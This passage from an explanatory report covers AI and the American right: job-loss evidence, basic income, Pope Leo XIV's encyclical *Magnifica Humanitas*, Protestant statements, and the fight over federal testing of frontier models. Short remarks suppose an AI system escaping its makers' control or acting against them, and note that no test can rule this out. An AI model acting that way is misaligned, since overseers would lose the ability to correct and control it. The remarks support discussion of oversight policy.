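Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job-search site, expects a shortage of workers, because at current immigration levels retirements will shrink the labor force by 5.9 million people by 2032. It does not expect the shortage to offset job losses from AI, because AI mostly affects well-paid office work, while the shortages come in jobs where AI helps least. McKinsey expects most of the declining jobs to be lower-paid ones in office support, retail and transportation. The two forecasts disagree about who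 will lose work, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either.

### Work and basic income

The argument about purpose applies even if nobody goes hungry. Ehrett writes that people need work that can support a family and give them dignity, and that most cannot "simply switch to a life of perennial leisure funded by wealth transfers." Catholic teaching has long held a similar view. Some technologists disagree. Elon Musk, for example, expects work to become optional and a "universal high income" to replace wages.

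Evidence for the conservative view dates to the early 1930s, when Marie Jahoda and colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The unemployed had more free time, yet they borrowed fewer library books and took less part in clubs and politics. They were also very poor, so the study cannot separate the effects of losing work from those of losing income. Later surveys that account for income generally find that the unemployed are less satisfied with their lives than others with similar incomes.

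In a 2014 German study, however, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed people became markedly more satisfied when they reached retirement, although they still had no work. Much of the misery of unemployment may therefore come from failing to do what other people expect. If AI ended the expectation that adults should hold jobs, some of that misery might end too. A conservative can reply that retired people, unlike a 22-year-old on a basic income, have a working life to look back on.

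Experiments with cash payments do not settle the question. In one of the largest American trials, which Sam Altman helped to fund, 1,000 low-income people received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked only one to two hours a week less than a comparison group. Their well-being did not improve greatly, and early reductions in stress faded. However, the participants could still get jobs, and no trial has tested what happens to a town where nobody can get one.

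Another argument for work over cash is about bargaining power rather than psychology. Workers can bargain or leave because their employer needs them, while people who live on payments depend on whoever votes for the payments. In an essay described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, makes a related case for putting full employment ahead of cash. He argues that workers with several offers can demand better pay and conditions. This argument seems to deserve more attention from conservatives than it gets, because it connects their concerns about work and concentrated power.

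### The example of the factory towns

Good research supports the skeptics' comparison with globalization. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated that competition from Chinese imports cost the United States between 2 million and 2.4 million jobs from 1999 to 2011. Many people did not move to another place or industry, although economists had expected them to, and the hardest-hit areas still had lower employment almost two decades after the shock began. Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson also found that where men's factory jobs disappeared, fewer young people married and more children lived with single mothers or in poverty. National conservatives say that economists focused on cheaper goods and overlooked the harm to families, and for this period they have a point.

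The comparison is weaker as a forecast. Imports hurt particular towns so badly because one industry often supported the whole town. Office jobs are more spread out, many are in large cities with other employers, and the people who hold them tend to have more education and savings. Congress can also tax the gains of an AI company in San Francisco, which it could not do with a factory in Guangdong.

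The people losing out so far are also different. *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?* (Guastella, 2026) describes an analysis by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market. The analysis found that the gap in unemployment between workers with and without degrees had shrunk, and that workers without degrees might have their best job market in years. The conservative press celebrated these findings. AI may threaten other politicians' voters before it threatens those of a populist who speaks for the working class.

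### The evidence in late 2026

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US published an estimate that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. RAISE US is a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. It is led by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb and backed by two dozen large companies and philanthropies, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). Irwin and Brown reported that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the 1.5 million shortfall to people whom companies never hired, not to layoffs.

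The size of the gap depends on the baseline. Earlier in the year Gad Levanon, Burning Glass's chief economist, had instead extended the hiring pattern of 2010 to 2019 and found 2.3 million missing jobs, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). The economy was recovering from the financial crisis throughout those years, whereas a baseline that starts in 2005 includes the crisis itself and so rises more slowly. The two estimates may also count somewhat different jobs. In *Missing Workers and Missing Jobs Since the Pandemic*, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin objected more generally to extending the pre-2020 trend. Job growth in those years came partly from falling unemployment, which could not keep falling, so the trend overstates how many jobs to expect.

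The estimate also does not establish a cause. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring. Quartz (2026) noted that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Marc Benioff of Salesforce had admitted to overhiring, and that laid-off workers had been in their jobs for only about two years on average. Employment in Levanon's white-collar industries peaked in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, when hardly any company could have replaced workers with it. However, employment in these industries is still falling, though a correction for pandemic hiring should have ended by now.

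*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of AI. It used monthly records from the payroll company ADP, following the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 million and 5 million employees in any month. It sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI can do, and compared workers of the same age across the groups. After November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of young workers in the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent.

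Two details favor AI as an explanation. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, while employment is flat or rising where they use it to help them do the task. The gap also remains when the researchers leave out technology companies or allow for interest rates and remote work. OpenAI (2025) has written that workplace assistants should "empower—not replace" workers, but both seem to happen in the payroll data, depending on the job.

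The researchers still call their findings descriptive, not causal. The gap shrinks when they compare occupations with similar levels of education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys than in data from ADP's clients, which are larger than average. The study is good evidence that something has gone wrong for young people in exposed jobs, and fair evidence that AI is part of the cause. The researchers also looked for economy-wide job loss and did not find it.

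In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, written for the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. Relative to other occupations, heavily exposed ones saw real wage growth fall by 6.7 percent after 2023, with no detectable change in employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, had found adjustment through hiring rather than pay. The employment results are compatible, because a study that pools all ages can miss a drop among the youngest workers. The wage results are harder to reconcile. Edlich and Slok found the largest effect among low-paid service workers, whose pay had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so part of what they measured may be the end of that boom.

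If AI were already replacing workers throughout the economy, national productivity should be growing faster than it is. Output per hour rose by 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.3 percent a year, faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle but about equal to the average since 1947. In the latest quarter it grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent with no increase in hours worked, but quarterly figures are erratic.

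Labor's share of output, the part that goes to workers as pay and benefits, was 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Hourly pay rose by only 0.7 percent after inflation over the year, much less than output per hour. These figures are consistent with the predictions of skeptics who fear that owners will keep the gains, but they don't prove those skeptics right, because labor's share had been declining for two decades before ChatGPT and can fall without anyone losing a job.

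In the newest figures, by contrast, job openings in October rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, and layoffs stayed near historic lows (Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*). One month of data is weak evidence, and the hiring rate did not change, but anyone who cites the missing jobs should also cite these figures.

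### Why Republicans propose so little

The America First Policy Institute's AI agenda has a section on standing up for the American worker, which proposes tracking the skills employers want, expanding vocational training and apprenticeships, and writing voluntary guidance on reliable AI agents. The institute wants to protect workers from being replaced by "incompetent, unreliable AI," but it offers them no protection from AI that does the job well, which is the case that worries people.

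Retraining is the remedy Republicans find easiest to accept, and the 2025 tax and spending law opened federal Pell grants to short job-training courses. But retraining has a discouraging record. In 2012, evaluators of the main program for workers displaced by imports found that participants were earning less after four years than similar workers who did not take part, although a later study found gains that faded over about a decade. Congress let the program lapse in 2022. Better results would probably require longer courses and income support for workers while they train, and therefore a larger federal program.

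A tax on automation would raise taxes on business investment, which Republicans have tried for decades to make cheaper. The 2025 law permanently allowed companies to deduct the full cost of new equipment at once. A conservative could defend a version of the idea that brings taxes on labor and equipment closer together. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that after the 2017 tax cuts, the United States taxed labor at more than 25 percent and equipment and software at about 5 percent. Equalizing the rates would end a subsidy for replacing people, and lower payroll taxes could close part of the gap. But cutting payroll taxes would reduce revenue, and taxing automation would require a definition of it, which is hard to write because even a spreadsheet replaces clerks.

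Income support is the hardest issue. The same 2025 law requires many adults on Medicaid, the health program for the poor, to work or care for someone to keep their coverage. The Heritage Foundation, writing about an earlier shortage of workers, recommended removing government barriers to work and streamlining welfare. Such policies are based on the assumption that jobs exist and people need a push to take them. If AI removes the jobs, these policies punish people for something beyond their control. But dropping the work requirement would mean paying healthy adults not to work, which conflicts with the same belief in the dignity of work that makes conservatives fear AI.

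Cass has proposed addressing this with a wage subsidy that the government would add to low earners' paychecks. The subsidy keeps the link between income and work and would help a call-center worker who has to take a lower-paid job, but not one who cannot find a job at all. Sperling would create jobs for such workers in caregiving, education and public services, using revenue from AI-driven growth. His plan fits the conservative argument about work more closely than anything Republicans have proposed, but it would make the government a much larger employer.

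## Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI and Protestant statements

The Catholic Church has taught about the rights of industrial workers since 1891, when Pope Leo XIII defended just wages and workers' associations in *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical, or letter in which a pope teaches the whole Church. Pope Leo XIV has said he chose his name partly because Leo XIII led the Church through the Industrial Revolution. He signed his own first encyclical on May 15, 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and the Vatican published it on May 25, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026).

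In *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Leo XIV addresses most of the questions that divide the American right over AI, including who controls it, what it does to work and whether people should try to outgrow human nature. He compares two building projects from the Bible. At Babel, people build a tower to reach heaven and make a name for themselves, and the project ends in confusion. In the book of Nehemiah, the people of Jerusalem rebuild the city's ruined walls, many of them repairing the stretch nearest their own homes. Both stories involve building, so Leo is not asking anyone to give up technology. The Vatican's short official summary, also titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, describes the choice as whether technical progress should be the principle on which a civilization rests or an instrument that serves human dignity.

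### Who controls AI and how fast they build it

Leo XIV's criticism of the AI companies starts from what Pope Francis, in *Laudato Si'* (2015), called the "technocratic paradigm," the habit of treating the world, and in the end people, as material to measure and control. Someone with this habit asks whether a tool is efficient and forgets to ask what it is for. Leo applies the idea to private digital power in paragraphs 92 to 96 of his encyclical. According to *Markets, AI, and Human Flourishing* (Abbott, 2026), a critical commentary, he regards data, algorithms, patents and platforms as new forms of power that a few firms can hold. His remedies include public oversight, independent review and treating data in some sense as a common good.

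C. S. Lewis thought public ownership of a technology would only hand its power to a government or a majority, whereas Leo wants governments to supervise AI companies. A conservative who admires both writers has to explain why officials would use that power better than the companies would. The best answer is probably that voters can remove a government and courts can overrule it, while hardly anyone outside an AI company can remove or overrule its chief executive.

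In paragraph 107 Leo XIV argues that alignment is not enough if a few people choose the values. If engineers learned to make a model do exactly what its makers intend, whoever ran the company would become more powerful, and so would a government that seized it. Solving alignment would remove the danger that AI serves nobody's purposes but increase the danger that it serves only a few people's. AI safety researchers can accept this and reply that alignment still has to come first, because a system that nobody controls will not follow values the public has chosen, either. Leo's claim is compatible with that reply, but a company does not answer him by publishing the values it trains a model to follow, as Anthropic does, because publication lets outsiders criticize the choice without giving them a part in making it.

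Leo argues for a slower pace in paragraph 106, and two of his other points support it. He writes that even the people who build AI systems have "only a limited understanding of their actual functioning," as quoted in Letters from Leo's *‘The Grand Humbling’*, an admiring newsletter. He also wants governments to act before job losses become severe. Studying how the systems work and preparing for job losses both take time. Skeptics who find extinction far-fetched can use this reasoning because it does not depend on that risk. Those who use it still have to answer Andreessen's objection that delay causes deaths, and a church that gives priority to the poor and the sick has particular reason to take that objection seriously. A slower pace would be easier to defend if it applied to the largest general-purpose models and exempted most medical tools.

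In paragraph 110, Leo also calls for "disarming" AI. He seems to mean more than weapons, since chapter five asks people to begin by disarming their words. Disarming a weapon means dismantling it or agreeing not to build it, but the meaning is much less clear for an industry, and people who want anything from a treaty to a ban can cite the same paragraph. According to the Vatican summary, Leo also fears that AI will make life-and-death choices in war automatic and impersonal. This is close to the position of the Catholic theologians who defended Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons.

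### What AI lacks

Leo XIV writes in paragraphs 98 and 99 that AI systems can imitate language and even simulate empathy, but "they do not understand what they produce." In his view, they lack the emotional, relational and spiritual perspective through which people grow in wisdom.

Dean Ball thought Leo had avoided the hard question. According to Letters from Leo, he wrote that people are building machines smarter than themselves at the things they care about most, and that this will be "a kind of grand humbling for humanity." He accused Leo of denying this by insisting that AI cannot "really" do one thing or another. He wanted the Church to explain what would still give human life meaning. Yuval Levin, who admired the encyclical more, made a related complaint in The New Atlantis that Leo had defined AI mostly by what it is not and had never dealt with the breakthrough in language at the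 center of the technology.

The dispute depends on what "understand" means. If it means being able to solve new problems correctly, AI's performance is evidence about how much it understands, and Leo's claim becomes harder to maintain as models improve. But Leo seems to mean having a life in which the answers matter, and no test of ability can refute his claim in that sense. That claim is then little help in predicting what AI will be able to do, because a system with no inner life could still take an accountant's job or escape its makers' control.

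Stephen Barrows of the Acton Institute, which promotes free markets on religious grounds, overlooked this when he drew an economic conclusion from paragraph 99. In *The Economics of Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), he wrote that AI's power to replace workers is "profoundly limited" because it cannot replace their wisdom and empathy. He is right that colleagues provide both, but an employer may be willing to lose those qualities if the machine is cheap enough.

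Leo inherited much of his account of intelligence from *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican offices issued in January 2025, under Pope Francis. It contrasts the narrow ability to perform tasks with human intelligence, which involves a body, relationships and a search for truth. It also warns that AI "may prove even more seductive than traditional idols," because the idols in the Psalms have mouths but cannot speak, while AI speaks or seems to. Perrigo quotes this passage in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*. Joe Allen similarly objects to accepting AI as a moral authority.

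The encyclical has more authority than the note because it comes from the pope and belongs to the Church's social teaching. A commentary that shares the encyclical's title, *Magnifica Humanitas*, calls this the main change. The note had already covered education, health care, work and war, and had applied subsidiarity to AI. The concern about concentrated power is not new either, since Francis asked in 2024 whether AI would enrich "the few technological giants." Leo adds the claim, in paragraph 17, that AI "challenges the categories of Social Doctrine from within," and that the Church must develop those categories in response. His treatment of data shows how this might work. Catholic teaching has long held that God meant the goods of the earth for everyone, so owners have duties to people who own nothing. Earlier popes had land and factories in mind. Leo extends the principle to algorithms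 and data, which many people can use at once and which often come from the public.

### Human limits and the "more than human"

In paragraphs 115 to 117, Leo XIV discusses transhumanism and posthumanism. Posthumanists go further than transhumanists because they no longer treat the human being as the standard, and some of them expect machines to succeed us. Verdon, who says he has no particular allegiance to biological life, is closer to the posthumanists.

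Leo defends the worth of human limits in paragraphs 118 to 122, as Kass and Hawley did in different ways. Bostrom's old reply, that cancer and dementia are limits too, is weaker here than it may seem. Catholics run hospitals worldwide, so they clearly do not regard every limit as good. The defensible claim is that a life with limits can be a good one, and that people learn patience and care for one another partly because they are weak and need help. Someone who believes this can try to cure any disease while rejecting the idea that a person who stays weak is worth less.

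The Vatican summary bases dignity on being made in the image of God, "without distinctions." On that view, a person with an engineered memory would have the same rights as everyone else, so Leo does not need Fukuyama's argument that enhancement would destroy the basis of equal rights. A Catholic objection to enhancement has to concern something else, such as the means people use or their attitude toward those who are not enhanced.

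The argument is most distinctive in paragraphs 127 and 128, where Leo presents grace as the true "more than human." Grace is help that God gives freely, and Catholics believe it lets people share in God's own life. The idea is much older than transhumanism. Athanasius, a fourth-century bishop, wrote that God became man so that man might become God. Dante coined the verb *trasumanar*, to pass beyond the human, to describe entering heaven in the *Paradiso*. So the Catholic answer to transhumanists is that people can become more than human, but through grace rather than technology.

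Grace is also a gift that nobody can patent or sell. Lewis asked who would gain power from the conquest of human nature, and with grace nobody does, because it doesn't come from a laboratory. Readers who don't believe in grace have no reason to accept this argument, but they can still accept the one about limits.

### Work in chapter four

Leo discusses work mainly in paragraphs 148 to 164. He draws on Pope John Paul II's 1981 distinction between what work produces and what it does for the worker, which Catholics call the subjective dimension of work. Barrows notes that Leo also defends trade unions and other associations, and warns employers against treating people as mere instruments. Abbott lists more specific fears. AI may reduce the skill a job requires, let software watch and manage workers, and force people to adapt to machines. It may also divide the economy between a well-paid technical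 class and many people with insecure jobs or none.

A call center could keep all its staff but install AI that listens to every conversation, tells workers what to say next and scores their tone of voice. Calls might get shorter, and the company would have no layoffs to disclose under Hawley's reporting bill. By Leo's standard, the workers would still have lost something important, because they would no longer exercise judgment.

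Leo wants governments to support retraining and protect employment, companies to report on the quality and dignity of their jobs, and workers to have a say in decisions about production. He also wants people with more resources to pay more in taxes. American skeptics share many of his fears but propose much less. One drawback of his program is that rules that make it expensive to dismiss people can also make companies reluctant to hire them.

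In Barrows's reading of the encyclical, unpaid work also helps people grow, which bears on the argument about basic income. If raising children or caring for a sick parent counts, people who live partly on public payments can still have dignified work. Conservatives who fear a life of leisure funded by transfers usually overlook this possibility. It would not help someone with no family to care for and no community that needs them.

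### Subsidiarity and an AI tutor

Leo discusses subsidiarity in paragraphs 68 to 72. The principle, named from the Latin *subsidium* ("help"), requires higher authorities both to help families and local bodies and to leave them room to act.

Suppose a public school district is considering an AI tutor for its ten-year-olds. This involves more than one decision, and under subsidiarity each belongs to the lowest level that can make it well.

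| Decision | Who should make it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a child uses the tutor at home | Parents | They know the child, and Catholic teaching regards them as a child's first educators |
| Which lessons it teaches and when a teacher overrules it | The school | Teachers see how a whole class responds |
| How long the company may keep pupils' data and who pays for harm | The state | One district is too small to enforce terms against a large company |
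| Whether the underlying model has dangerous abilities | The national government | Schools everywhere use the same few models, and testing them takes rare expertise |

The principle includes helping the lower levels. The state could pay for experts to advise small districts, and the national government could publish test results that parents can read. The principle also applies to the company. If the company decides how the tutor answers a child's questions about God or sex, it has taken over a decision that belongs to parents, even with no government involved.

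Subsidiarity counts heavily against the 2025 moratorium, which would have stopped states from acting and provided no national protection. But the principle does not always favor states over Washington, and it is compatible with national testing of frontier models. People who accept it can still disagree about who is competent to do what. Abbott cites it against both corporate and government centralization, and concludes that regulators should generally let companies experiment without prior permission.

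### Why the encyclical fits no party

Conservative skeptics of AI welcomed the encyclical, and Vance called it "very profound" in an interview with NBC News. But its politics are awkward for them, because Leo XIV defends migrants (paragraph 81) and international institutions (paragraph 64), while national conservatives want less immigration and distrust bodies such as the United Nations. Thiel regards global governance as a greater danger than the technologies it would restrain. Leo could not use Allen's phrase "algorithmic immigrants," because it depends on the audience resenting human immigrants. In *AI, Papal Encyclicals, and Eternal Hubris*, published on the conservative site HotAir, Welborn (2026) objected to the encyclical's length and political themes.

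These parts bear on the argument about AI. If dignity does not depend on ability or usefulness, it does not depend on nationality either. A slower pace for AI will not last long if only one country adopts it, so restraint requires some way for countries to agree. A nationalist can accept Leo's view of work and reject his view of borders, but then needs another way to slow the race with China.

Democrats may like what Leo says about taxes and migrants, but he also upholds the Church's opposition to abortion. Some Catholics thought he had not gone far enough against AI. Letters from Leo reported that Matthew Walther, editor of the Catholic magazine The Lamp, called AI "unambiguously evil" in The New York Times and wanted the Church to resist it outright. Walther also disliked seeing Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, on stage at the Vatican launch.

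Olah said that AI might displace human labor on a very large scale and that "We need moral voices that the incentives cannot bend," according to Fortune (2026). He was inviting outsiders to press companies like his own, which a public relations exercise would not require, though Walther's discomfort is understandable because Anthropic gains respectability from appearing beside a pope. Zvi, writing from the AI safety side in *RTMH*, agreed with Leo's most basic point, that people can steer the technology and should not leave it purely to markets and strategic pressure, but thought the encyclical contained central errors. Three months after publication, the encyclical was still gaining supporters, including Bill Gates, as McLellan reported in *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical* (2026).

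### Andreessen, Sacks and Thiel

The tech right's quarrel with Leo began before the encyclical. On November 7, 2025, he posted a message asking everyone who builds AI to "cultivate moral discernment as a fundamental part of their work" and to develop systems that reflect justice, solidarity and reverence for life. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the large technology companies, reproduced the text. According to TORCH, a humanities research center at Oxford, Andreessen replied only with a popular meme, a picture of a skeptical magazine journalist interviewing the actress Sydney Sweeney. Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen Deletes Post Criticizing the Pope After Backlash* (2025) reported that he deleted the post after a backlash that included people from his own industry.

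The meme probably hurt Andreessen's cause more than it hurt Leo. *The Pope Offers Wisdom*, which collected reactions on the forum LessWrong, quotes a technologist who feared that such mockery would make Americans hate the industry and lead to heavy regulation. Leo had asked engineers to think about right and wrong. He had not asked for a slowdown or a law, so the manifesto's objections to regulators and central planners don't apply.

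Sacks gave a more serious answer to the encyclical. He warned that governments with sweeping power over AI would eventually use it for surveillance and control, and called this "the real alignment problem." Letters from Leo replied that this argument conveniently protects companies in which Sacks invests, but that does not show the argument is wrong. Leo and Sacks agree that it matters who chooses a system's goals, but disagree about whether to fear companies or governments more. The Pentagon's attempt to force Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance supports Sacks's worry, although his own side was in government at the time. His argument is strongest against giving officials control over models' outputs, and much weaker against requiring companies to test for dangerous abilities or let outsiders examine their systems.

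Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said he had not known that "tech editorializing" was part of a pope's job, but popes have written about industrial technology and its owners since 1891. Burgum also defended data centers as good for humanity. He may well be right, but Leo can agree and still ask who controls what runs in the data centers.

Thiel made the harshest charge, saying a few weeks after publication that the pope was "working for the Chinese Communists," according to Bär in *Pope Leo XIV, Peter Thiel, and the Future of Humanity*. There is no evidence that Leo serves Beijing, but the reasoning behind the insult deserves an answer. Moral appeals restrain only people who listen to them, and American engineers are more likely to listen to a pope than Chinese officials are. If Leo persuaded only the Americans, he might help China. His support for international institutions is a partial answer,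 because an agreement would restrain both countries, but China would have to consent to it. Thiel also rejects that answer because he fears global authority even more than falling behind, which leaves him no way to slow a dangerous technology everywhere.

### Free-market Catholics

Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote the most detailed economic criticism for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute. He praised Leo's concern for workers and the poor but thought the encyclical confused moral ends with economic means. Abbott argued roughly as follows:

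1. Catholic doctrine can say that the poor deserve help, but not which policies will help them.
2. Wages rise when workers become more productive and more firms compete to hire them, so rules that make hiring expensive hurt the people with the fewest options.
3. People notice when a machine takes a job. They seldom notice the lower prices and new businesses that follow, and these matter most to poor families.
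4. Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff, so complicated rules protect them from small rivals.
5. Officials respond to incentives too, and the industries they regulate may capture them.

*Markets, Mercy, and True Prudence*, a shorter version for Catholic readers, repeats the point that good moral ends do not guarantee sound economic means.

The first step has support in Catholic teaching. John Paul II wrote in 1991 that the Church has no economic models to offer, and Catholics may disagree with a pope's practical judgments while accepting the moral principles behind them. This is a reason to examine Leo's proposals one by one, but it does not show that any of them would fail.

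The second step works best for technology that helps people do their jobs. Employers who can buy an AI system to do the whole job don't need to compete for workers, so productivity can rise while wages stay flat. The fourth step is a fair warning about rules that cover every business using AI, but rules that apply only to the few companies training frontier models are unlikely to drive out many small competitors. Abbott accepts that concentrated power is a legitimate worry. His fifth step is probably the strongest, because Leo relies heavily on public authorities and, in Abbott's account, gives too little thought to how they fail. Subsidiarity could supply some of the missing caution.

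Not all free-market Catholics objected. Barrows called the encyclical magnificent and pointed to paragraph 158, where Leo says economic freedom is necessary and must benefit everyone. Barrows agreed that economists cannot treat workers as one more resource to optimize. He and Abbott want similar economies and differ mainly over how much Leo's moral language commits a reader to particular policies.

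### Protestant statements

No Protestant office can speak for all Protestants, so their statements are shorter and come from many groups. In April 2019 the policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published a statement of principles that many evangelical leaders signed. Russell Moore, who then led the policy arm, said in a news release that the church must insist on uses of AI that respect the dignity of people made in God's image, as Christianity Today (2019) reported. Each of the statement's twelve articles affirms some claims, denies others and cites the Bible.

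The last article allows that AI may far surpass many human abilities but denies that it could ever have the same worth as a human being. The evangelical signers avoid Ball's complaint about the encyclical because they base human worth on what God has decided, so they don't need to show that machines cannot understand. Leo also bases worth on the image of God, but he adds an account of what machines lack, which gives critics another claim to dispute.

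In June 2023 the Southern Baptists became the first national denomination to adopt a definitive statement on the ethics of AI, according to The Baptist Paper's *SBC messengers adopt historic resolution on the ethics of AI*. Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* reported that they declared that "God alone has the power to create life" and asked for "the utmost care and discernment" in developing and using AI. They also acknowledged that the technology offers great opportunities. Such resolutions do not bind member churches, and this one has no program for work and taxes comparable to Leo's.

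The denomination did not address AI again in 2026. It adopted eleven resolutions in June, two weeks after the encyclical appeared. The one closest to the subject states that digital tools can support a church but cannot replace people meeting in person, according to Baptist Message's *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions* (2026). Leo would agree about the value of meeting in person, but he would have more trouble with the resolution on immigration. It affirms love of neighbor and the enforcement of immigration law but, unlike resolutions going back to 2006, does not mention a path to legal status, as RNS's *Southern Baptists oppose amnesty, political violence, women pastors at annual meeting* (2026) noted.

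Evangelicals have been more specific about state laws. In 2025, the National Association of Evangelicals joined other religious leaders in asking Congress not to stop states from regulating AI, according to its *Faith Leaders Oppose Federal Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence*. The association reasoned that AI can do both good and evil, that even good uses have unintended consequences, and that federal and state governments both have a role in protecting citizens. When Republicans tried to add preemption to the defense bill that autumn, faith leaders opposed it again in a November 24 letter published by ARI (2025), a group that favors AI regulation.

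A Catholic could reach the same conclusion through subsidiarity. Some Protestants have a similar principle called "sphere sovereignty," which comes from Abraham Kuyper, a Dutch Reformed theologian who became prime minister in 1901. Kuyper taught that God directly gives the family, the church, the school and the state their own authority. In the case of the school district with the AI tutor, a follower of Kuyper would ask whether a question belongs to the family or to the state, and would be slower than a Catholic to let the state step in when a family is struggling.

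The sharpest contrast with Leo is a letter that two evangelical ministers, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, sent to Trump on May 21, 2025. Other Christian leaders later signed it, and the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025) gives the text. The ministers told Trump that he led the world "by Divine Providence" and proposed an advisory council, with religious members, to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. They wanted AI to cure diseases and solve practical problems, but opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control." Perrigo reported that the institute, which campaigns to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, had shared the letter with journalists.

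Moore and Rodriguez also wrote, "We must win," and said they did not want the AI revolution to slow down. Leo asks for a slower pace and looks to international institutions, while they looked to an American president and an American victory. Their position is consistent if winning means having the best tools for medicine and industry. It is hard to maintain if winning means building superintelligence first, because the winner will have built what they oppose. The letter does not say what the United States should do if China gets close to superintelligence first.

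Its request was also modest, since Trump could have appointed the council without restricting any company. By 2026, some church leaders had gone further, joining other Trump allies in asking him to require testing of powerful models.

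## Humans First and its ties to AI safety groups

On May 15, 2026, more than 60 Trump allies, including about three dozen church leaders, wrote to the president asking him to require government approval of the most powerful AI models before companies release them. Humans First, a conservative group, organized the letter. Its chair, Amy Kremer, is a Tea Party veteran who helped organize the rally beside the White House on January 6, 2021. Steve Bannon and Brendan Steinhauser also signed, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also lists Michael Toscano, Geoffrey Miller, and Jason Van Beek, who is from the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group.

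WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* reported that the signers wanted Trump to issue an executive order. They pointed out that governments strictly control nuclear materials and certify aircraft. They thought models that could help someone design a bioweapon, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets deserved the same care. "We know that we cannot trust these companies to police themselves," they wrote, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026).

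The comparison with aircraft works for abilities that testers can measure, such as finding flaws in software, but less well for loss of control. Regulators check an airplane for failures that engineers understand, but nobody has a test that proves a model will never act against its makers. The signers could answer that companies should not release what nobody can test, but requiring approval would then amount to a ban on some models.

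### The order Trump dropped and then signed

Six days later, Trump was due to sign an order that required much less of the companies. The administration had taken up the idea after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company limited its release. Under the draft, developers could choose to let national security agencies examine a model for up to 90 days before its release. The draft explicitly ruled out a licensing requirement. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated their support.

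The draft order contained neither the compulsory testing nor the government veto that Humans First wanted, but Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg still persuaded Trump to drop it. According to Kahn, Sacks had reportedly indicated that week that he would not oppose the order. He then told Trump that voluntary vetting might work like licensing in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. He also called the draft "just something doomers wanted," according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Sacks had grounds for suspicion because a week earlier Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had suggested a system like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs. Susie Wiles had rebuked Hassett on social media.

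Trump signed a very similar order on June 2. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable changes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The review window shrank from 90 days to 30, and the commerce secretary gained a formal role. Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly Vance's counsel, thought Sacks had succeeded in delaying the order but lost the larger fight.

Under the final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models," using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The government also helps choose the "trusted partners" who get early access. The test does not cover biological weapons or financial markets, which the letter's signers had both named.

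Sacks's prediction about licensing partly came true. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organizations. In early August the leading companies agreed to a framework for reviewing models under the order. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework, so most of the industry could not tell which models it covered or who the trusted partners were.

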